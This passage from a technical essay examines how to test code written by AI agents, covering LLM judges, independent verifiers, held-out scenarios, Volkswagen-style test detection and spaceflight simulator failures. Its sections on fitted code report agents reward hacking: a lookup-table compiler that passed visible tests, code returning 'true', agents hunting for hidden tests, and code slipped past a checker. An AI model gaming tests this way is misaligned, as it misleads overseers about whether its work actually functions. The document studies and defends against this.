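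A tester can run the same payment scenario twice, once with a lost reply and once without, and require the same charges in both ledgers. This test detects a service that charges twice when a reply is lost. It doesn't detect a service that always charges the wrong amount, such as €4, because the same mistake appears in both ledgers.

The tester can also compare the new service with an existing one, such as the version the agent is replacing. This requires no written specification, but the old service's faults count as correct behavior, and deliberate improvements in the new service count as faults. Tests that an agent derives from its own finished code have a similar weakness. Mughal and Bilal explain that such tests can catch a later change but not a bug that is already in the code.

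If no older service exists, an agent can write several versions and compare them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is

*F*₁*F*₂/*T*

If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests and their failures are independent, they should share 0.9 failures on average. With the average excess found in the study, they would share about 2.3. The overlap was even greater on inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed, where tests are often most needed.

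A majority vote among five versions raised reliability only from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When one model wrote all five versions, the figure was 24%. Many of the models were small or old by late 2026, so the exact figures may have changed, but agreement among versions from one model is still weak evidence that they are right.

### A language model as judge

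Some outcomes are hard to check with ordinary code. For example, if the software writes free-form replies to customers, a tester can't list every acceptable reply. McCarthy gives this as a reason StrongDM uses a language model as judge, since much of the company's software contains an AI agent.

A judge can assess only what the tester shows it. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated support desk that issues refunds. A fixed script produced 100 correct runs, and a program created 300 faulty ones by making one change at a time. In one type of fault, the desk issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged.

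A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with those four fault types. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. However, it then mostly overlooked false promises in the final reply.

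Real failures can be harder to judge, even with the whole record. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five judge models on customer-service conversations in which an AI agent claimed success but the database showed otherwise. The best judge scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges overrated confident statements such as "your refund has been processed". They were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The two studies' results may also differ because Mohammadi's correct runs all followed one short procedure, which makes a departure easy to spot, while Advani's agents took many different routes.

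LLM judges can wrongly accept or reject a run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists cases in which a judge accepted a run despite an unmet condition such as "cheapest", and others in which it rejected a successful run because the change wasn't visible on the screen.

To catch the double charge, the tester could give the judge the payment processor's ledger, but a simple program can count the charges in it more reliably. It makes sense to check money, permissions and stored data with ordinary code, and to use the judge only for questions that code can't answer.

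### StrongDM's satisfaction score

StrongDM's satisfaction score is the share of runs that, according to the judge, would probably satisfy the user. It suits software whose behavior varies between runs, because the same scenario can succeed nine times and fail the tenth.

The judge's mistakes change the score in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Let *θ* be the true share of satisfactory runs, *q*₁ the probability that the judge accepts a satisfactory run, and *q*₀ the probability that it rejects an unsatisfactory one. The expected score is

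*s* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

The first term counts good runs that the judge accepts, and the second counts bad runs that it accepts by mistake. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, the values in their example, the score overrates poor software and underrates good software:

| True share of satisfactory runs | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |
| 100% | 90% |

A team that knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

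*θ* = (*s* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

A score of 87% then becomes 95%. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of runs. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled runs narrow the estimate of the true share to a range of ten percentage points. That range is narrow enough to tell poor software from good, but not to tell one failure in 100 from one in 1,000.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is only slightly better than chance, because the denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies any error in the score. Even recent models can be this weak at related tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, review correct and incorrect versions of the same code changes. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the incorrect versions, and the strict ones rejected 41–58%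 of the correct ones. The denominator was at most 0.15 for every model, so the correction would multiply an error in the score by about 6.7 or more. The models were reviewing code, not runs, so a judge with a full record of a run might do much better.

A judge can rank two versions of a program wrongly if its error rates differ between them. Suppose 90% of version A's runs are satisfactory and 92% of version B's. The judge accepts 95% of good runs from both, but it rejects 90% of B's bad runs and only 60% of A's, because A ends its bad runs with a confident message. A scores 89.5% and B 88.2%, so the worse version looks better. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens the gap, to 90% against 87.6%. Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, when two models answered the same exam questions and the correction used one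 set of error rates for both. A new version written by an agent may well phrase its messages differently, so the team needs to check the judge again on that version's runs.

Judge error also weakens the rule of three, the rule that *n* clean runs limit the failure rate to about 3/*n*. If the judge recognises a failure with probability *q*₀, the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* *q*₀)

With 10,000 clean runs and *q*₀ = 0.7, there could be up to 430 failures a day at a million daily uses, instead of 300. Because *q*₀ is an average, it may not hold for each kind of failure. A judge that recognises 70% of all failures may catch every crash but no double charges, and then the clean runs put no limit on the number of double charges.

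The score also depends on the mix of scenarios. A service that fails only when two copies of a request overlap scores 80% if 20% of the runs contain an overlap, and 99% if 1% do. A team could therefore raise its score by adding easy scenarios.

Users may also disagree about what is satisfactory. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that everyone shares one correct oracle. In StrongDM's field, for example, an employee may be pleased to get into a folder that the security officer wanted closed. McCarthy's essay doesn't give the judge's error rates or the score StrongDM required for release. Stanford Law School's commentary notes that no industry standard sets a sufficient score.

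### The circularity objection

Stanford Law School's commentary raises a more basic objection, that StrongDM's method uses the same kind of technology to write the code and to decide whether it works. A human tester has different assumptions from the programmer and makes different mistakes, and the commentary argues that testing is useful because of this difference. If the AI that writes the code and the AI that checks it have the same blind spots, adding scenarios won't remove the risk that both miss the same fault.

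If the judge and the code shared a misreading, this would be a common-mode failure, as when a twin and the code tested against it share a misreading of Stripe's error 409. A judge with that misreading would accept the service starting again with a new key after a 409.

The objection is strongest when the judge relies only on what it learned in training. Mughal and Bilal distinguish how an oracle reaches its verdict from what could justify that verdict. If a judge compares a run with a written requirement, the requirement can help justify the verdict, even if the same model built the software. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that a checker that consults an independent source adds evidence even when it uses the same model. But just over half of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review describe oracles that use no specification.

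### An experiment with independent verifiers

Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier finds faults that the builder's own tests miss, and whether the verifier should be a different model. They registered their two main hypotheses before running the experiment.

The comparison used three small Python services, each with ten requirements. One handled documents and payments, one booked rooms, and one managed equipment loans. Sion and April wrote the first, and two models that had no other part in the comparison wrote the others. Each service had a correct reference program and a set of seeded faults, 46 across the three. Each fault was a small edit to the reference program that made it fail a hidden set of tests while still passing the visible ones.

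The experiment ran five times on each service, for 15 runs in total:

1. A builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the specification and the visible tests, then wrote a program and its own tests.
2. A verifier with a fresh context, meaning that it had none of the builder's conversation or tests, wrote tests from the specification alone.
3. The verifier then read the builder's program and added more tests.
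4. The builder received any counterexamples, but not the test code, and could repair its program or dispute the finding.
5. The researchers ran the tests against the seeded faults.

In one condition the verifier was also Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in another it was GPT-5.5, from a different company.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Tests that were genuinely wrong | Runs in which the tests blocked a correct program |
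|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 of 15 |
| The same model in a fresh context | 95.4% | 0.7% | 14 of 15 |
| A model from another provider | 85.1% | 2.3% | 4 of 15 |

The fresh context helped the same-model verifier detect faults. Its detection rate differed from the builder's on 12 of the 46 faults and was higher on 11 of those. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For example, the builder had correctly tied each idempotency key to the user but never tested this, so its tests missed a fault that tied the key to a login session instead. The verifier's tests sometimes caught that fault.

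The verifier's most useful tests were those it wrote from the specification alone. They were also the best at exposing unclear requirements, such as whether an empty idempotency key is valid, a question the builder never raised. The oracle cannot give a correct verdict on a question that the specification leaves open.

The improvement came only from the room-booking service and the researchers' own service. On equipment loans, the builder and the same-model verifier each caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which covers 165 open-source applications, supports the finding about the builder. Agents' programs passed up to 93% of the reference tests, but the tests the agents wrote from the same specifications were much weaker at catching deliberate faults. Agents seem better at implementing a requirement than at thinking of ways to test it.

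### Wrongly blocked programs

The release gate at first blocked 14 of 15 correct programs, but most of the blocks were not the verifier's mistakes. The researchers' harness, the program that runs the tests, called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the reference. This caused 282 of the 323 test failures that Sion and April had first counted as invalid tests. When they ran the same tests properly, the number of blocked programs fell from 14 to 8. When they also removed the tests that were actually wrong, it fell to 2. Both of those programs were blocked because of an odd password rule that the specification had left open.

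Across all the verifier conditions, 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. If each test independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, 100 tests will include at least one wrong test about half the time. The gate therefore has to show a person which tests failed and which ones the builder disputes. In one run, the builder correctly explained that the verifier's tests had failed because of missing arguments.

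A harness can also report success when it should report failure. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that 14 failed review sessions, including crashes and unreadable outputs, were mistakenly counted as reviews that found no problems. A release gate with that error would pass unchecked code. Seeding a known fault, such as a double charge in the twin's ledger, is a simple way to check that the whole setup can still report a failure.

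### Whether the judge should be a different model

Sion and April's result is good evidence for giving the verifier a separate context, because the same model did better when it hadn't built the program. It is much weaker evidence on whether to use a different model. They compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have scored lower because it is worse at this task, even if using a second provider helps in general. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run, compared with about 126,000 for Claude.

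The experiment also couldn't test the main reason for using a different model as judge, which is that a model that misunderstood something as builder may repeat the misunderstanding when it judges. All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so none had a fault caused by misreading the specification. The seeded faults were edits to someone else's program, not Claude's own misunderstandings. They were also small, local changes in small services and may not resemble the faults agents introduce into large systems. Because no faulty program reached the gate, the study doesn't show how many the gate would have stopped.

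Other evidence gives some support to using different models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model whose answers tended to resemble their own. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from being checked by a model from another family. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, programs written by different models shared fewer failures than programs written by the same model, but still far more than chance would produce. However, none of the ten reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* was a reliable check on the other models' code.

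Using a second model to judge a run is worth trying, but an independent source of facts, such as a ledger or a comparison with the live service, is a firmer basis for a verdict. Properly measuring how much a second model helps would require harder tasks, on which the builder makes its own mistakes, and verifiers of similar ability from several providers.

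## Code fitted to the tests it is given

Even with a faithful twin and a reliable oracle, test results can mislead if the agent has shaped its code around the test scenarios. StrongDM's engineers met this problem early. Their charter ruled out writing code by hand, and McCarthy recalls that they did not get very far until they added tests. The agent then took shortcuts, including code that just returned "true". Suppose a function decides whether an employee may open a folder, and its only test checks that a permitted employee gets in. A function that always returns "true" passes this test but also lets in everyone else.

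The tests become the agent's target because it stops revising its code once they pass. Stanford Law School's commentary connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The commentary also predicts that subtler versions of writing "return true" to pass a test will be harder to catch.

McCarthy points out that when a test is stored with the program, the agent can rewrite the test to match the code, or rewrite the code to pass the test trivially. StrongDM therefore often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, data that researchers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned something general. Willison likens the arrangement to hiring an outside team to attack the software, which works well but has traditionally been expensive.

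### The luckiest of twenty versions

A program's score on held-out scenarios can be too high, even if the program was written without any knowledge of them, when the team uses the scores to choose between versions. Suppose an agent produces 20 versions of the payment service. Each would pass 90% of all possible scenarios, and their failures are unrelated. The team scores all 20 on the same 50 held-out scenarios and keeps the version with the highest score, which will probably be above 90%.

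A typical version passes about 45 of the 50 scenarios, but some pass more by luck. The best of the 20 versions scores 97% on average, and 98% or more about half the time. It is no better than the others, so it will score about 90% on fresh scenarios.

If *m* versions each pass a scenario with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them passes all *n* scenarios is

1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*m*

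For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 50:

| Versions scored | Average score of the best | Chance that at least one passes all 50 | Average score of the best on fresh scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 20 | 97% | 10% | 90% |
| 200 | 99% | 64% | 90% |

An agent that makes dozens of versions a day can reach 200 in about a week. A team that releases the first version with a perfect score would then probably release a program that fails one time in ten. More scenarios help a lot. With 5,000, the best of 20 versions would score only about 91%. Versions from one agent also tend to share faults, which makes a high score by luck less likely.

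An agent that can see its failures edits the code to remove them, which can raise the score much further above the program's real quality than luck would.

### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured this effect on 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads JSON data to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests each cover a single feature, and the agent can run them as often as it likes. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test might need all three in one query. A reference program passes both sets, so the tasks are possible.

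The gap for one program is the share of visible tests it passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes.

The experiments included about 2,000 runs and used three coding agents: Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Visible scores were nearly perfect in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the two scores differed by roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods used to choose which versions to develop further.

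Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (Zhao and colleagues report 28 in their abstract and 27 in their main text). The worst-case gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so the trend predicts the gap on any particular project poorly.

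Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to interactions between features, whose number grows faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, for example, and 100 make 4,950. Having fewer tests relative to program size may also have contributed. The long tasks had an average of 54 visible tests and the short ones 53, although the long programs were about nine times the size of the short ones.

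Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. The models in the study were current in early 2026 or before, so newer ones would probably do better.

### A compiler that could not compile

One task was to write a C compiler, which translates programs written in the language C into a form a computer can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. When given a program, its "compiler" looked it up in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

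Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. The search method, called AIDE, develops whichever version has the highest visible score, so it chose the lookup table. A less effective search method might have kept the better program.

Most of the failures were less blatant. On the database task, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and each piece passed its own test, but the pieces shared no record of which columns existed. When a query joined employees to departments and then grouped the result by department, the grouping code couldn't find the column that the join had added.

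| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table C compiler | 97% | 0% | Compile any program outside the visible tests |
| Codex's earlier C compiler | 53% | 43% | Handle many features of C |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | Combine features in one query |
| Claude's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | Reject many invalid programs |

The last program in the table, from an appendix to *SpecBench*, is a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. It was developed against GCC's "torture" tests rather than for the benchmark. These tests are more than 900 C programs that a good compiler should handle, and it passes all of them.

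Claude's compiler failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests, and nearly all the failures were on invalid programs. For example, it accepted a program that gave three numbers to a function that takes two. The torture tests check only that a compiler handles valid programs correctly, so nothing in its development had exposed the weakness. A payment service tested only with valid requests could similarly accept a charge of minus €40.

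The 83.3% pass rate probably overstates how well the compiler does on new tests. About half of the held-out tests came from the torture suite, which the compiler's developers had already used. If the compiler passed all of those, it passed only about two-thirds of the rest.

### More tests and more attempts

Zhao and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of showing the agent some tests that combine features, while leaving the held-out tests unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one counts for about nine points. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, it hardly changed.

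The result makes sense if agents lacked information on some tasks and ability on others. A test that requires combining the features helps an agent that could have combined them but had no reason to, while an agent that can't work out a common design may write another special case for each new test.

More attempts didn't reliably help either. In *SpecBench* the gap remained as the search continued, and in some settings the worst cases got worse. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, shows the trend more clearly. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible test timed each program on its own, but the real goal was to speed up the training of a complete AI model. The difference between the visible success rate and the real one grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. The agents probably found the easy improvements first,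 so in later steps they had more to gain from quirks of the test.

Sion and April found no gap in their experiment, which is consistent with these results. Their builder was a newer model working on small services, with at most five rounds to revise its code. One specification also spelled out subtle interactions between features, the kind of thing SpecBench's agents got wrong. In a pilot on 20 short programming problems, the builder failed the hidden tests only once, on a test that required behaviour the specification had not settled. Sion and April don't conclude that the problem has gone away.

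### Whether "reward hacking" is the right name

Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. The term fits the lookup table exactly but the database less well, and they say the agent was not deliberately hacking in that case. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits and many more failures to combine features or handle edge cases.

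A gap can appear even when nobody has fitted anything to a test. Suppose a programmer who never sees the tests writes features that each work 95% of the time, independently of one another. Tests of single features will pass 95% of the time, but tests that need five features will pass only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). This 18-point gap arises only because the second kind of test is harder. So the gap measures how far the visible tests overrate a program, but it doesn't identify the cause.

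*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) uses "reward hacking" more narrowly, for wrong programs that pass because the agent actively exploited leaked information, not for those that pass because the tests are weak. In one of the paper's experiments, an automated review flagged 30% of attempts for overfitting to visible tests. Those attempts passed the final tests 52% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so fitting code to visible tests may often be a sign that the agent is struggling.

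Most of what SpecBench found seems better described as failure to generalise than as exploiting the tests. Either problem can leave a customer charged twice, but they need different remedies. Restricting what the agent can see and checking how it worked help against exploits, but they won't help the agent design a database whose parts share information.

### How held-out scenarios wear out

StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that "runs until the holdout scenarios pass (and stay passing)", so the agent can stop only when its code passes them. If the agent also learns which scenarios failed and why, it uses that information to make its next change, and after enough rounds the scenarios are no longer an independent test of the code.

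Suppose the payment service can meet 5,000 different situations and handles 500 of them wrongly. It fails 5 of 50 held-out scenarios, so it scores 90%. The agent receives reports of the five failures and corrects only those situations. The score rises to 100%, but the service still mishandles 495 situations, so its real pass rate is only 90.1%. If each correction had instead removed a cause shared by 100 situations, the five corrections would have fixed all 500, and the score would also be 100%. Testing on 50 fresh scenarios would distinguish the two outcomes, because the narrowly corrected service would fail about five of them and the fully corrected one would fail none.

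A language model used as a judge can also become less reliable as code is resubmitted to it. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) had one language model write code and another check it and send back corrections. They limited the exchange to two rounds because, in longer ones, the first model sometimes got incorrect but valid-looking code past the checker. They didn't measure how often this happened, and both models were GPT-4o, which is now old. But each rejection gives the first model information about what the checker accepts, so the risk probably applies to newer models.

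*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that some agents also looked for hidden tests or other scoring information when working on hard tasks. Held-out scenarios therefore have to be stored where the agent can't access them, not just left out of its instructions.

Sion and April reveal less about the tests by returning counterexamples without test code. For a double charge, the builder would learn that its code sent a payment request, retried it after a timeout and created two transactions, and which guarantee this broke. It would not see the test, the other inputs the test tries or a suggested repair. The verifier then reruns all its tests on the new version, and the exchange ends after three rounds. A builder could still write a special case for the counterexample, so the tests still lose value with use, but more slowly.

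Fresh scenarios are a stronger remedy. When a held-out scenario exposes a fault, the team can move that scenario to the visible tests, where it will catch the fault if it returns, and write a new held-out scenario to replace it. The team can also keep a final set that it runs once, on the version it intends to release. If that version fails and the agent repairs it, the team needs a new final set to test the repaired version.

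*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, gives agents visible tests for most tasks because engineers normally have such feedback while they work. Without visible tests, the instructions might have to be unnaturally detailed. The benchmark's final score comes from stricter hidden checks, which for some tasks include repeatable runs with seeds the agent has not seen.

Simulators are well suited to randomising test conditions. Each run of the payment scenario can draw new names, card numbers, amounts and delays from a seed. Code can't pass by looking up stored answers, because the inputs never repeat. But changing the details doesn't create new kinds of situation, which is why TigerBeetle's search fuzzers could miss a serious bug despite their random data.

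Asking the agent to criticise itself works less reliably. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier study, agents reviewed their own history for signs of hacking whenever the visible score improved. The share of tasks where the visible score improved without a real improvement fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics programs but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

Monitoring what the agent does may work better. The Qwen Team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored agents' actions while training a model. On three versions of a standard benchmark, the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These results come from training a model, not releasing a program, but a team could inspect its agents' logs in the same way. The Qwen Team doesn't expect any fixed set of checks to keep working as models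 improve.

### When code can respond to the simulator

Fresh scenarios still run in the simulator, so they can't reveal code that behaves well only there.

Suppose a program receives exactly the same inputs in a simulated run as in a real one, including the times and random numbers. It will do exactly the same thing in both, because a difference that never reaches the program can't affect it. Now suppose that one input differs, such as the web address of the card processor. Call this input *z*, with *z* = 0 in the simulator and *z* = 1 in production. A program could follow this rule:

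- If *z* = 0, charge once per order.
- If *z* = 1, charge again on every retry.

The program would pass any number of simulated runs, because *z* is 0 in all of them. More passes would lower the limit given by the rule of three, but they would not lower *d*, the share of uses in which the simulated run passes but the real one does harm. All of the program's double charges count toward *d*.

A simulated run is therefore evidence about production only if the code cannot respond to the differences between the simulator and production, or if the team has separate grounds to believe that it does not. Almost no simulator strictly meets the first condition, because some difference nearly always reaches the code. Engineers have usually relied on the second without thinking about it. A human programmer has no reason to make the number of charges depend on a web address, and is unlikely to do so by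 accident. That assumption is weaker for code that an agent has revised many times to raise its score, because changes that raise the score tend to be kept.

Code can come to depend on the twin's behavior without the agent intending it. Suppose the service should recover when the payment processor takes more than two seconds to reply, but its simulated twin always replies in five milliseconds. The recovery code never runs, so the agent can break it in a later revision without failing a scenario. In production, a slow reply then causes a double charge. Robot programs can similarly come to depend on details of simulated physics.

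When an agent revises code many times against one simulator, the code can come to depend on the simulator's errors, and it is hard to know which ones. This makes it harder to judge whether the simulator is faithful enough.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known program fitted to its tests was written by people. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. Cars that met the standard in the laboratory emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

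The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the test was predictable, so repeating it would only have produced more good results. In the European Union's official test, a car drove on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes under precisely defined conditions. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) argues that relying on this single test made the scandal possible.

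The exposure came from outside the official tests. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a press release from California's air regulator (CARB), credits researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation with raising questions about the cars' emissions through independent analysis. A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) warned all manufacturers that it might test any car on other driving cycles and under other conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet. This in effect randomised the test conditions, since manufacturers could no longer be sure how a car would be tested.

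The lookup-table compiler had the same defect as Volkswagen's cars, because it worked only under test conditions. Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive the regulator, but an agent may have no such aim.

### What would reveal the dependence

Researchers call software of Volkswagen's kind "doped", and they have worked out how to test for it from the outside. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) proposes that a program is clean if small departures from the standard test cause only small changes in the result. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned this into a test for cars. In simplified form, if *v* is the speed in the official test and *v*′ the speed in a modified one, a clean car satisfies

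if |*v*′(*t*) − *v*(*t*)| ≤ κᵢ at every time *t*, then |NOx′ − NOx| ≤ κₒ

The researchers set κᵢ to 15 km/h and κₒ to 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. They tried this on a Nissan van with a Renault diesel engine, on rollers in a laboratory:

| Test drive | NOx, mg/km | CO₂, g/km |
|---|---|---|
| Official speed pattern | 180 | 189 |
| Same pattern with faster acceleration | 204 | 186 |
| Same pattern with small, regular changes of speed | 584 | 182 |

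The small changes in speed more than tripled the van's NOx emissions, taking them far over the limit, though its CO₂ emissions fell slightly. This is strong evidence that the van's low result depended on the details of the official test, but it doesn't establish why. The researchers also chose the limits themselves.

Engineers can test a payment service in a similar way, by taking a scenario that passes and changing something that should not affect the charges, such as the twin's web address, the format of its identifiers or the date on the simulated clock. They can also slow its replies to the speed of the live processor. If the ledger changes, the code depends on the altered detail, which is easy to identify when engineers change one at a time.

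A team that uses coding agents also has an advantage over people who test cars, because it has all the code. Biewer and colleagues worked from the outside because manufacturers rarely disclose their software. A person who opened the C compiler and found a 2,900-line table of stored answers could reject it without statistics. StrongDM gives up this check by forbidding human review, although an AI reviewer could still look for code that mentions test data or behaves differently at a particular address.

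Biewer and colleagues acknowledge that passing such tests can't prove that a program is clean. Engineers can try only a limited number of changes, and the code may depend on a detail they didn't think to vary.

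## How simulators have missed real failures

Passing a simulated test can also be misleading when nobody has fitted the code to the test. This can happen in four ways, and a single failure may involve several of them.

| What the testers did | How a faulty payment service could then pass |
|---|---|
| Replaced a real component with a model | The twin of the card processor keeps order numbers of any length, but the real processor cuts them short and confuses two orders |
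| Tested parts separately | One part records amounts in euros and another reads them as cents, and each passes its own tests |
| Used the wrong physics or parameters | The simulated network never delays a message by more than a minute, but the real one sometimes does |
| Never ran the situation | No run includes the night when the clocks go back and an hour of timestamps repeats |

A simulator can miss a failure because it replaces a real component, for example with a twin that has gone out of date. It can also miss a failure because it never runs the situation that causes it, as with the TigerBeetle upgrades that no fuzzer tested.

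Spaceflight offers well-documented examples because space agencies investigate their failures and publish much of what they find. People, not AI agents, wrote the code in the three cases below.

### Ariane 5 and the missing trajectory

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the inertial units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement.

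The units came from Ariane 4 and ran nearly the same software. One routine aligned them before launch. It had no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because Ariane 4 had needed it in case the countdown paused late. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed.

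The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The supplier had tested the inertial unit rigorously by itself, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. At another site, engineers simulated complete flights with many real components. They had planned to include the real inertial units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They gave four reasons:

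- The units had already qualified in their own tests.
- The artificial signals were too imprecise for checking navigation.
- Engineers can make a model fail on demand, but not a real unit.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection.

Lions accepts these arguments as technically valid but thinks the engineers should have sacrificed some accuracy to test the whole system. The models gave more precise measurements than the real units would have in the simulation, but they left out the code that failed.

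The supplier tested the real software without the Ariane 5 trajectory, while the flight simulations used that trajectory with a model in place of the software. Longer simulations would not have helped, and neither would more unusual flights, since the planned flight was enough to cause the failure. A more detailed model would have helped only if it had reproduced the faulty conversion. Testing the real unit on the planned flight would have exposed the fault. To see the need for that test, the engineers did not have to suspect an overflow, only to doubt that success on Ariane 4 would carry over to Ariane 5.

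They had identified seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, reasoning that each either had a physical limit or a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that they had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

### Starliner and the early end of a simulation

Boeing's Starliner capsule, built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, first flew to orbit on 20 December 2019, without a crew. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2020) explains that some of the capsule's automatic actions depended on mission elapsed time, a clock that counts from launch.

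Boeing's Starliner capsule should have copied the time from its Atlas V rocket during the final countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time, but it did so nearly 11 hours before launch, according to *NASA Shares Initial Findings from Boeing Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). After separating from the rocket, the capsule did not fire its engines to reach a stable orbit, because by its clock the time to do so had passed hours earlier. Controllers sent a manual command, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station, and it landed two days after launch.

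Boeing and United Launch Alliance, the rocket's maker, had simulated the launch using computers loaded with Starliner's flight software, but the simulations stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, says that running the test "a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the error. Boeing tested the rest of the mission in segments because a single run from launch to docking took more than 25 hours.

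Those later segments presumably missed the fault because a test that starts after separation needs a clock setting, and the testers probably supplied the correct one. If each segment had started from the state in which the previous one ended, the wrong time would have carried over.

Running a normal flight through its next planned event would have revealed the problem, without a more detailed simulator or an unusual scenario. Mulholland says the team had not recognised how much depended on the clock, but the longer run would have exposed the problem even if no engineer suspected the clock.

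The clock error prompted a search for other faults, which found a more dangerous one. Before re-entry, the capsule drops its service module, which must then steer clear of the capsule. The module's propulsion controller needs one map of its thrusters and valves while the module is attached and another after it separates. SpaceNews reports that the documents describing the controller's connections gave only the map for the attached module, and Boeing's software also lacked the second map.

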